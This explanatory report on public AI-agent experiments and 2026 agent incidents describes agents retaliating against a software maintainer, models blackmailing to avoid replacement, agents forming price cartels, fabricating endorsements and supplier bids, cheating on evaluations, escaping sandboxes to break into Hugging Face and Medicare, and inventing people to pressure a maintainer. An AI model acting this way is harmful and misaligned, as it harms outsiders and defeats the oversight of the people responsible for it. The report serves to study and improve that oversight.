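The paper also describes five failed attempts, including one in which an agent refused to help forge the sender of an email. Listing only the successful attacks would make the agents look helpless. Readers can't calculate a failure rate from these cases, because the researchers chose them as representative examples from an open-ended exploration. Readers also can't compare the two models fairly, because all the Kimi agents were on one server and both Claude agents were on the other, with different participants.

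The full Discord conversations are online, so a reader who doubts that an agent followed a stranger's order can look up what the stranger wrote. Outsiders cannot do this for the conversations between MJ Rathbun and its operator.

The study was less successful at reproducing the independence of a private agent. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. Many got stuck during set-up until a researcher installed something for them. Software bugs may explain part of this, but Shapira and colleagues saw no unprompted use of the timers even after an update on 10 February fixed some of the bugs. MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of activity may therefore have come more from its operator's instructions than from the model. The operator had told the agent to create reminders for almost everything and to stop asking what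 to say.

### What nobody had planned

One privately run agent researched a named stranger and published an attack on him because he had refused its work. None of the organised experiments had produced such a case, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier example outside a laboratory. Sage's agents had annoyed programmers with thank-you notes, and the agents in Agents of Chaos spread defamatory claims among themselves, but neither group retaliated publicly against an outsider.

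The operator also split the agent between companies so that none could see all of its activity, told it not to ask before replying to strangers, and left it running for six days after it had attacked one of them. Few responsible research teams would make these choices, but people running agents at home can easily make them, so it is useful to know what happens when they do.

Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference who was behind the attack, because harassment now takes little effort and is hard to trace either way. That is true for someone in his position, but it makes a large difference to anyone trying to prevent the next attack. If the operator ordered it, the most useful remedy would be a way to identify operators. If the agent became combative by editing its own soul file, OpenClaw could lock that file or make the owner approve changes. If a model wrote the attack on fairly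 ordinary instructions, its developer should train it differently, but no developer knows whether the model was its own.

A researcher who had the chat history, the edits to the soul file and the name of the model could recreate the moment when Shambaugh closed the proposal, run it a hundred times and count how many runs led to an attack. Without them, someone could still try this in a sandbox with the published soul file and several likely models. The result would be useful, but the published file may differ from the one the agent had on 11 February.

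The public learned of the incident because the agent happened to attack someone who could recognize what had happened and write about it. Shambaugh told Weiss he had been lucky because the agent identified itself as an agent and he knew enough about the technology not to be afraid of whoever was behind it. He also had hours to spend that day writing his own account. Someone without those advantages might have taken the post for the work of an angry stranger and kept quiet. The operator hadn't read the post before it went up and would have had little reason to tell anyone.

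## What public experiments reveal that tests and ordinary use do not

None of the organised experiments produced anything like the attack on Scott Shambaugh, but they did produce plenty of other behaviour that their organisers hadn't planned for. The table lists the main examples, some of which developers may also have seen in their own unpublished tests.

| Behaviour | Where it happened | Had a published test shown it first? | Did it need real people, a long run or an unusual scaffold? |
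|---|---|---|---|
| Losing touch with reality while running a shop | Project Vend | Yes, the simulated shop Vending-Bench | A long run |
| Giving discounts to nearly anyone who asked | Project Vend | Not Vending-Bench, whose customers couldn't talk | People who could talk to the agent |
| Obeying a document after calling it a forgery | *The Wall Street Journal* | Not Vending-Bench | Determined people |
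| Searching for days for a list that didn't exist | AI Village | None known | A long run with several agents |
| Turning a charity's refusal into an endorsement | AI Village | None known; simulated agents later lied to suppliers | A long run with several agents |
| Enraging a stranger with a polite thank-you email | AI Village | No, since a sandbox has no strangers | A real recipient |
| Inventing a phone number for an official form | CRUX | None known | None of these; a mock form would do |
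| Forgiving a late employee for months | Andon Market | None known | An employee and a long run |
| Publishing an attack on a critic | Private OpenClaw agent | Partly; models had tried blackmail in a laboratory | A real refusal, and perhaps unusual instructions |

Five of the nine behaviours needed real people. Only the attack on Shambaugh may have needed an unusual scaffold, and it is also the only one from outside the organised experiments. In the closest laboratory result, which Anthropic reported in 2025, models resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement (mentioned in *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026).

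### The same shop without the people

Andon's founders built their first real shop from the code of *Vending-Bench*, so the shop and the test make the closest available comparison between a public experiment and a laboratory test. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent looked up wholesalers online and emailed them, and GPT-4o wrote the replies using facts about the real companies. A second agent played the worker who stocks the machine and collects the cash.

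A program simulated the customers. For each product, GPT-4o set a normal price, normal daily sales and a price elasticity, which is how sharply sales fall as the price rises. The program calculated each day's sales from these figures, adjusted them for the weekday, season, weather and range of products, and added random noise. Each model got five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Its score was the value of its cash and unsold stock at the end.

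Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task for five hours. In its worst run, though, Sonnet sold nothing. It tried to stock the machine on the morning a delivery was due, before the goods had arrived. When this failed, it concluded that the business was collapsing and announced its closure. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with "total nuclear legal intervention" over goods that had already arrived.

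Backlund and Petersson's results showed, without a real shop, that an agent running a business can lose track of what is happening in it. They published these results in February 2025, weeks before Claudius promised to deliver orders in a blue blazer.

The simulation represented customers with a formula, so the main thing the real shop added was customers who could talk. They could ask for a tungsten cube or claim to be the boss. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Petersson says this was the biggest reason agents did worse in the real shop, because people "created all of these strange scenarios".

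Andon could have had GPT-4o play customers who haggle, but only if someone had thought of haggling first. Real shops are a good source of such ideas. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the newer version of the simulation lasts a simulated year, draws on lessons from real deployments, and includes adversarial suppliers.

Another company's model later gave discounts too easily as well. In a 2026 conference talk, also called *Vending-Bench*, Petersson says that when Google's Gemini was running the Stockholm café, a customer asked for 99 percent off and got it. Andon replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was harder to manipulate but refused to give an influencer anything free in exchange for advertising the café to a claimed 17,000 followers.

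When Andon asked the new manager to justify the café's opening hours, it checked the records and concluded that the hours were ideal because there were no sales outside them, even though the café had never opened at any other time. A laboratory could test for this mistake by giving a model a page of sales figures, but somebody would first have to think of the question.

Real services also produce errors that a designer would be unlikely to write into a simulation. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, says that system errors led Luna to try to hire someone in Afghanistan.

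A simulation is better for seeing how far a breakdown goes when nobody helps. When Sonnet repeatedly announced that its business was dead, the only response was an automatic reminder to continue, repeated until the run ended. At Anthropic, people argued with Claudius and it soon returned to work, though the arguing may not have been the reason.

### Cartels that the real shops never had

Andon has also found behaviour in simulation that nobody has reported from its real shops. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines and can email each other. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that earlier Claude models formed price cartels, lied about refunds and used their control of competitors' supplies to pressure them. Luna and Mona have no known AI-run competitors with which they could fix prices.

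Simulations can also provide rates. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12, according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. No single shop could provide this comparison. The comparison is still rough, because a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in ten if both models were equally prone to forming cartels.

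A simulation's final score can hide all of this, so simulations, like public experiments, need someone to read their logs. *AutoVend* (2026) lists five newer benchmarks that simulate online or physical shops, and says such tests evaluate agents mainly by their economic results. Claude Opus 5 did very well by that measure, finishing an Arena test with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model set a Vending-Bench record while fabricating supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

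### Was it the length of the run?

Many of these failures came late in long runs. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that long runs can fail more often simply because they contain more steps, even if no step gets harder. If an agent makes a certain kind of software repair correctly 80 percent of the time, it will get four in a row right only about 41 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even if the fourth repair is no harder than the first. Only a result well below 41 percent would suggest that doing the repairs together made them harder.

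Peng and colleagues call this gap the horizon residual and calculate it as the natural logarithm of the predicted success rate divided by the actual one. If the agent completes all four repairs only 10 percent of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, so the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as its short-task results predict. The residual doesn't show what caused the gap, and finding the cause takes further experiments. The agent might be distracted by its own history, or it might have damaged the code with an earlier repair.

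An agent's earlier changes can make later bugs harder for it to fix. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark made of chains of related bugs. Agents fixed 58.9 percent of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5 percent when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Nearly half of the later failures examined (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same systems could fix from a clean start.

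Nobody seems to have compared an agent that has months of notes from a public experiment with a fresh copy given the same task, though Sage could do this. In Vending-Bench, the initial mistake took only a moment, so a test covering one simulated morning could measure how often it happens, but the escalating letters needed a longer run.

Running out of memory does not explain the Vending-Bench failures well either. Sonnet kept making sales for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up. Across nine models, there was almost no correlation between when memory filled and when sales stopped, though nine averages are too few to rule out some effect.

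### Repeating what happened once

Researchers have begun looking for ways to repeat real events. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replays weeks of recorded news, market prices, financial filings and Reddit posts to agents on a simulated clock. An agent might have to watch a prediction market for four weeks and raise an alert before the price moves. It can decide when to wake up, but it never sees anything dated after the current simulated time. The recordings date from after March 1, 2026, which is later than all the known training data cutoffs of the tested models, so the models are unlikely to have seen these events already.

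The weeks are recordings, so Jin and colleagues could run the same model through them several times. On all eight tasks, differences between repeated runs of the same set-up accounted for more of the variation in scores than any other factor they measured. Some agents kept sleeping too long, forgot their instructions or ran out of money before the end, and such habits affected a whole run. If the Village's agents vary as much, a second Village with the same models and goals could turn out quite differently.

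However, Reddit users in a recording can't answer the agent's posts or complain about its emails, so a replay reproduces the long duration of a public experiment but not people's reactions to the agent.

Andon can copy a real agent's environment at a chosen moment, including everything that has happened to the agent so far, and continue from there in simulation. Petersson, who calls this forking, described using it after Gemini, which was running one of Andon's radio stations, agreed to play a song strongly associated with Nazi marches. Andon replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90 percent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time. In some runs, Gemini wrote that it needed to be careful because of the song's history and then played it.

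This replaced an anecdote with rates for one request. Twenty-five refusals clearly separate Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 from Grok, but they don't prove that either model would never comply. A model that played the song one time in ten would still have about a 7 percent chance of refusing 25 times in a row.

Andon doesn't appear to have published a similar test of Luna's recommendation to fire an employee.

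OpenAI applies a similar idea to ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have a new model write the next response. They compared the estimated rates of misbehaviour with what happened after four GPT-5-series releases and found the estimates informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* presents the method as a complement to targeted tests.

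Ordinary use can reveal rates to whoever holds the records. This is usually the developer, so outsiders have to trust the developer's count. Regenerating one response also reveals less about what an agent would do over the following week than a fork does.

### A worked example

In the following example, the size of the public project matches the latest figures for the AI Village, but the other numbers are invented.

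Suppose 27 agents run for 8 hours a day, 5 days a week, for a total of 1,080 agent-hours a week. Suppose also that some harmful behaviour occurs on average once in 10,000 agent-hours, and that each hour is independent of the others. The expected number of cases in a week, m, is 0.108, and the chance of at least one case is 1 − e^(−m), or about 10 percent. Over a year, or 56,160 agent-hours, the chance is over 99 percent.

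If private users ran similar agents for a million hours a week, the agents would produce about 100 cases, but most users don't read their logs or publish what they find. If users reported 1 percent of cases, there would be an average of one report a week, and the chance of at least one report in a given week would be about 63 percent.

| | Cases expected per week | Share that becomes public | Chance the public learns of one in a week | Chance in a year |
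|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public project, staff notice every case | 0.108 | 100% | 10% | Over 99% |
| Public project, staff notice half | 0.108 | 50% | 5% | 94% |
| Private use, 1 in 100 reported | 100 | 1% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| Private use, 1 in 1,000 reported | 100 | 0.1% | 10% | Over 99% |

On these assumptions, private use gives the earlier warning unless users report fewer than about one case in 900. The public project has the advantage of a full log of its one case, while a private report may be only a screenshot. A public project may also reveal a behaviour first if private users have a strong reason to hide it or don't recognise it as a problem.

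The assumption that hours are independent overstates the public project's chance of revealing a harmful habit if that habit depends on an agent's particular history, as some did in ReLiveGym. Running the same 27 agents for longer then doesn't help much. If one agent in 100 develops such a habit, the chance that at least one of the 27 has it is about 24 percent, and it stays there until Sage adds agents or restarts some with fresh memories.

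### When the scaffold rules it out

Some behaviours cannot appear in the Village because its scaffold doesn't allow them. MJ Rathbun could edit the file that defined its personality. A Village agent can write its own notes, but Sage's staff write the instructions at the start of every prompt. If the attack on Shambaugh depended on the agent's changes to its own personality file, the Village would not produce a similar attack however long it ran.

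Private users might produce such a case fairly quickly. Suppose one private agent-hour in 1,000 uses the unusual scaffold, and the behaviour occurs once in every 100 of those hours. A million private hours a week would then include 1,000 on the unusual scaffold and about ten cases. If 1 percent of cases were reported, the public would have about a 10 percent chance of hearing of one in any given week, and over 99 percent in a year.

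*OpenLife* shows how far a new scaffold can move an agent from the kind of work done in the Village. Masumori and colleagues ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks with no assigned task. They started with OpenClaw and removed or reversed default instructions that discourage an agent from acting unprompted or trying to preserve itself. An agent that used up its monthly budget counted as dead.

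Early on, the first agent spent most of its daily budget waking up every few minutes and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it named itself sami and rewrote its personality file around a message to "the next self who wakes up". The agents later earned some outside income. They also changed how often they woke. By contrast, the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, which ran on a more ordinary OpenClaw set-up, never used their timers unprompted.

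Masumori and colleagues call their work a proof of concept rather than a controlled experiment. They created accounts for the agents, made repairs and changed the software during the project, and the agents could learn that they were in an experiment. As a result, nobody can tell which scaffold change caused which behaviour. But a Village agent doesn't have to survive on a budget, so it has much less reason to act like sami.

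Jin and colleagues provide better evidence that details of a scaffold matter. They varied only the tool an agent used to schedule its next action. On two browser tasks, agents that chose how long to sleep sometimes skipped whole days of work, while agents started by a scheduler at fixed times did far better. A public project with one scaffold would produce only one of these results, and observers might attribute it to the model.

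### Single runs

One shop and one app prove little. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) says the shop is positioned as "a controlled experiment", but Andon has no second shop to compare it with. Changing the café's manager from Gemini to GPT-5.5 didn't create a controlled comparison either. Petersson says the café lost 6,000 (he doesn't give the currency) in a few months under Gemini and seemed to do better under GPT-5.5, but only Gemini ran it during the burst of publicity at the opening.

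Kapoor and colleagues argue that researchers need large samples to measure an agent's average performance but not to find the best it can do. One published app shows that an agent can publish an app, and one invented endorsement shows that a model can invent one without being asked. Other people can then look for the same behavior, but a single case doesn't show how often it happens or whether one model does it more than another.

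A long enough run can also show that a behaviour is rare. If staff would have noticed a behaviour but never saw it in a year of 56,160 agent-hours, they could be about 95 percent confident that it occurs less than once in 18,700 hours (the total divided by three). This again assumes that the hours are independent, and it applies only to those models in that scaffold.

Sometimes one run represents the rest. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) gave groups of ten agents a simulated town for 15 days, with the same roles and rules in each town. They ran each configuration several times, and each configuration's broad outcome stayed the same, although the exact numbers varied. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten agents survived and committed no crimes. With Grok 4.1 Fast, fights and arson spread, and all ten were dead within four days. They could say that these runs were typical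 only because they had repeated them.

The researchers also found that models behaved differently in a town that mixed models from four companies. This limits what the Village can show about any single model, because every Village agent works among agents from other companies. A Claude agent might behave differently in a group of only Claudes.

### Agents that suspect a test

Agents may also act differently when they think someone is testing them. Petersson reports that in Vending-Bench, Fable 5 considered not refunding a customer for a defective item because the customer was simulated and the loss would hurt nobody. The model's awareness of the simulation may have made it look worse than it would in a real shop. Another model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, so the rate of misbehavior measured in a simulation could be too high or too low.

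This suspicion seems hard to train away. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, describes a short training run that began with examples chosen to contain no mention of tests. The model's awareness of being tested rose anyway.

Public experiments partly answer this objection because their customers and money are real, but that helps only if the agent believes they are. Some Village agents wrote as though they were in a simulation when they weren't, and CRUX's organisers told their agent that they were testing it. Andon's forks, which are copies of its shop's agent, may do better. When Petersson asked one during his talk whether it was in a simulation, it answered that it was running "a very real store", which is what its history implied. That answer doesn't establish how the copying affected its behaviour.

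Models also raise the possibility of a test during real deployments, for instance when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, according to one reply in a LessWrong discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Such failures and changes happen often on a home computer, so agents in private use may suspect a test about as often as public ones.

More realism doesn't always change the result, either. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated tester the instructions, tool descriptions and code from real deployments. Its tests became harder to tell from real use, and their realism score rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, but how often models cheated on coding tasks didn't change significantly. This is encouraging for tests of cheating on code, but it doesn't show how a model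 treats a customer it believes is imaginary.

### Goals fit for an audience

Organisers choose goals they can defend in public and that people will want to read about. Willison found such experiments interesting and said they "often throw out amusing anecdotes". One of AI Village's 2026 posts, about agents training their own leader, is subtitled "A barking simpleton". People are also more likely to write up amusing failures than dull ones, so amusing failures look more common than they are.

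A harmless goal doesn't guarantee harmless behaviour. Sage's agents invented endorsements from a charity while pursuing the goal of reducing global poverty. Forged documents also turned up when Anthropic gave Claudius a fridge to run, though nobody there had set out to study them. Goals like these are useful because misbehaviour is harder to dismiss as obedience when the agent wasn't told to misbehave.

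The objection is stronger when the goal itself is harmful. Sage won't, and shouldn't, tell its agents to harass a programmer. Researchers can set harmful goals in a simulation, where arson does no real damage, but they must then account for agents recognizing that the town is simulated. Only outsiders such as ChaosGPT's creator are likely to set such goals on the live internet.

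## Who can watch, stop and trace an agent

Organisers who refuse to set harmful goals miss some of what outsiders would discover. In return, they are supposed to supervise the agents, which requires three separate things: recording what an agent does, reading the record in time, and being able to stop the agent. In the table, "in time" means before the agent's action affected someone outside the experiment.

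| Case | Recorded? | Read in time? | Who could stop it | Traceable to an operator? | Who can read the logs | Who bore the cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Nearly everything | Not the 2025 emails; staff now approve messages first | Sage | Yes, though some recipients blamed Anthropic | Anyone; researchers can request the full data | Charities, journalists, programmers |
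| Project Vend | Yes, mostly in Slack | Mostly | Andon and Anthropic | Yes | Andon and Anthropic | Mostly the shop and its hosts |
| Andon Market and Café | Nearly everything | Often not | Andon | Yes, though Mona wrote to officials as an employee | Andon | Staff, suppliers, officials, Andon |
| CRUX iPhone app | Everything | No; one check a day | The researchers | Yes | Anyone | Apple's reviewers, slightly |
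| Edge Esmeralda | Messages, negotiations and votes | Not reported | Residents and organisers | Yes, through the resident's ticket | The votes are public, most of the rest is not | Residents |
| MJ Rathbun | Probably, on the operator's machine | No | The operator | Not by name | Public posts only | Scott Shambaugh |

### Plenty of records, few readers

Even the private agent probably left a full record, because OpenClaw saves transcripts by default. Someone could also have switched off each of these agents. MJ Rathbun's operator could have done so at any time during the six days the agent kept running after its attack on Shambaugh.

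People rarely reviewed agents' actions in time, and when they did, it was more because of the set-up than because they read diligently. In Anthropic's offices, Claudius's orders and emails went through a person, so people saw many of its mistakes before they did any damage. When an agent could act alone, a reviewer had only until the action was finished to stop it. The Village's agents could write to anyone in 2025, and CRUX's agent submitted its form within 45 minutes.

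Outsiders can do little to review the logs. In their survey of open-world evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues found that often only the people who ran an experiment write it up, with little independent verification.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Several incidents in 2026 suggest that AI developers and government testers do no better, even though they have security teams, closed computer systems and monitoring software.

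That summer OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Agents that were supposed to be isolated got onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their test. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

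| 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alerts did not grasp how much this mattered |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cyber evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, fixed the known faults, and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
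| 11 to 13 July | Nothing | Agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A security alert | Began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | The link to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

On 27 June the company had everything supervision requires: a record, people who had read it within a day or so, and the ability to stop the run. They decided they didn't need to stop it. Faster software wouldn't have fixed this failure, which was different from the Village's, where nobody was reading the emails.

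The repair in early July also failed. OpenAI closed the gap its agents had used, but the agents found another way out the day after the evaluations resumed.

OpenAI already used AI monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many of its main training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring during the investigation to catch the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred. An alert would also have helped only if the response had been better than the one on 27 June.

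### Who checked OpenAI's account

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. Scientific American quotes its first account, in which Hugging Face said the attacker was an autonomous agent but didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI didn't know either. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

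OpenAI later gave two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, access for an independent investigation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That week covers the attack, but the three missed warnings in the table came before it and the detection came after. Outsiders have therefore examined the agents' behaviour more closely than the company's response. To its credit, OpenAI itself published the dates of the missed warnings and the detection.

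### 83 days before Australia heard

On 19 June, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved data that wasn't public, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the following months from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had noted the breach by 12 August, during a review of old agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. This was 83 days after the breach. (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, which it still was in California. Counting from there to the Australian date of the email gives 84.)

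OpenAI went up to 54 days without noticing what its agent had done, then knew for at least 29 more without telling the agency. Better monitoring could have shortened the first part of the delay, but OpenAI decided not to tell the agency sooner.

The email went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff found it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He said it had since learned to share partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email.

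By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was also using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of old data for more incidents, which cost over $500,000 a day. Much of this review came months late.

### The wiki that outsiders found

In another incident, Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune*, a large group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Independent researchers traced the activity. Linford (2026), in *External Investigators Caught 3,700 OpenAI Agents Loose on a Wiki*, a newsletter post that relies on other press coverage, puts it at about 18,000 messages over six weeks.

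Those researchers believed that OpenAI had not noticed the agents. But unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the agents for weeks. If the employees are right, the problem was again how OpenAI responded to what it knew.

The researchers could do this work because the messages were on a public website. Simon Willison had also used public material to reconstruct the Village's email to Rob Pike. Medicare's portal left no similar public record.

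### 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in late July. It had set agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and run it 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the live internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions that agents took on the real internet, in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

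AISI attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos runs, or about 21 percent, and in one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The runs weren't independent, so these shares aren't reliable rates. One agent left public messages inviting others to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions belong to one connected line of activity, so a rerun could produce far fewer or far more.

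The activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only three days later, on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff began reading the agent's record within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. Kapoor and colleagues, whose team includes three AISI researchers, recommend this kind of live monitoring.

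The laboratories' agents were stronger than Sage's or Andon's and were working on hacking tasks with protections removed, which is much harder to supervise than a charity appeal. These incidents therefore don't show that laboratories are more careless than Sage or Andon. But the laboratories' extra staff and equipment didn't produce timely review, and because nobody expected the agents to deal with real people, nobody had prepared for what those people would need to know.

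### Knowing who is not knowing why

Tracing an agent's action to an operator is separate from explaining the action. An operator can take responsibility, apologise and repair the damage without knowing why the agent did it. Anthropic was responsible for Claudius but never found out what set off the blue-blazer episode. In the MJ Rathbun case, the public has seen the agent's personality file, which gives some clue to its behaviour, but has no named operator to complain to.

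A victim can trace an agent most easily when its messages name the operator or project behind it. Pike knew within minutes whose agent had written to him, because the email named the AI Village. Hugging Face had a security team and its own AI tools, but didn't learn whose agent was responsible until OpenAI came forward. If an agent conceals its origin, as AISI's did with invented people, the operator's own records are the only reliable way to trace it, and the victim can't see them.

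Explanations take longer and tend to stay incomplete. AISI cites several contributing causes, including a very hard task and faulty instructions that, in a number of runs, led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI still can't tell to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test, or when they understood the people were real.

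OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its evaluation, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed among themselves came from those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating. They continued their break-ins because they had read about the test online and concluded that an answer alone wouldn't earn credit, although OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were worried about.

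OpenAI also built a test to measure how readily a model would attack infrastructure during these tasks. With the scaffold and instructions that ChatGPT's customers get, this tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic never reported a controlled repeat of this kind for Claudius. The result suggests that much of the cause lay in how OpenAI ran the model, and it means the incident is a poor guide to what the public product does. The figure comes from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in it.

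### People who never agreed to take part

Hardly any of the people these agents dealt with had consented to it. Customers at Anthropic's shop knew they were dealing with an AI, and residents at Edge Esmeralda had signed up for one. The charities that got the Village's emails, the candidates who didn't know Luna was an AI, and Apple's reviewers had not consented.

Agents repeatedly caused trouble for people who maintain projects open to the public. Shambaugh maintained a free software library. The maintainer in AISI's case had to deal with invented characters demanding approval for bad code. On the German wiki, according to Linford, a single human moderator fought the agents over deletions and lost four to one. Agents can easily reach projects like these because anyone may contribute, and many have nobody assigned to handle abuse.

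These people also did some of the supervision. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code didn't know there was an experiment, but performed the timely review that AISI had not arranged. An evaluator shouldn't count that review as one of its own safeguards.

### What Article 60 would require

The EU's AI Act has rules for something close to these experiments. Article 60 allows a provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system, to test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before putting it on the market, outside the supervised "regulatory sandboxes" that national authorities run. It covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, managing workers, credit scoring and law enforcement. The main conditions are these:

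- The provider submits a testing plan to the national authority and gets it approved. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules that out.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months, with a possible extension of six more.
- People who take part give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. There is an exception for some law-enforcement tests.
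- Qualified people oversee the test.
- People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

Most of the experiments fall outside Article 60. They took place mainly in the United States, and selling snacks or publishing a breathing app isn't a high-risk use. The Stockholm café may be an exception, because it is in the EU and Mona hires and manages staff. Whether Article 60 applies there depends on whether running the café counts as a test before release or as ordinary use.

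Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. The testing rules in Article 60 are in a separate chapter, which the original timetable applied from 2 August 2026. The postponement doesn't by itself delay those rules, but it probably leaves companies with little reason to use them, because until the high-risk duties start, a company can put the same system into ordinary use without meeting those duties.

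Article 60 is still a useful standard for experiments outside its scope, and current practice falls well short of it. No outside authority is known to have approved any of the plans. The Village has run for about 18 months, and Andon's lease is for three years.

Of the conditions, reversibility best distinguishes the cases. Andon's staff could have disregarded Luna's recommendation to dismiss an employee, because people had to carry it out, but nobody could take back the email to Pike. An approval step before each outside contact, such as Sage now has, largely meets this condition.

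Consent is harder to copy, because an agent would have to write to strangers to ask their permission to write to them. Organisers can and should ask employees, customers and job candidates in advance. For everybody else, the realistic options are to keep the agent from contacting strangers or to have a person decide each time whether the message is worth the intrusion. A consent rule would also have done little in the OpenAI and AISI cases, where nobody had planned to involve other people. Requiring approval of the plan might have helped in those cases, since an official could have asked AISI why its agents needed the open internet.

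### What changed afterwards

Some of these early warnings led to corrections. Andon showed Claudius what it had paid for its stock, and Sage banned unsolicited email and later added its approval tool. AISI has said it will restrict internet access in its cyber tests, add monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and check that tasks have a permitted solution. It is also searching past evaluations for similar behaviour.

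OpenAI announced the largest changes. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or evaluation. Responders to the most serious alerts should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the responders had no doubt that the activity was real, so such a rule would have helped only if someone had rated the alert as serious.

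The company also now rewards its models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping, and it is building exercises to teach them to distrust instructions from other agents. No developer is known to have retrained a model because of a finding from the AI Village, Project Vend or CRUX. Those findings have mostly led to changes in scaffolds, house rules and, in Andon's case, a simulated test.

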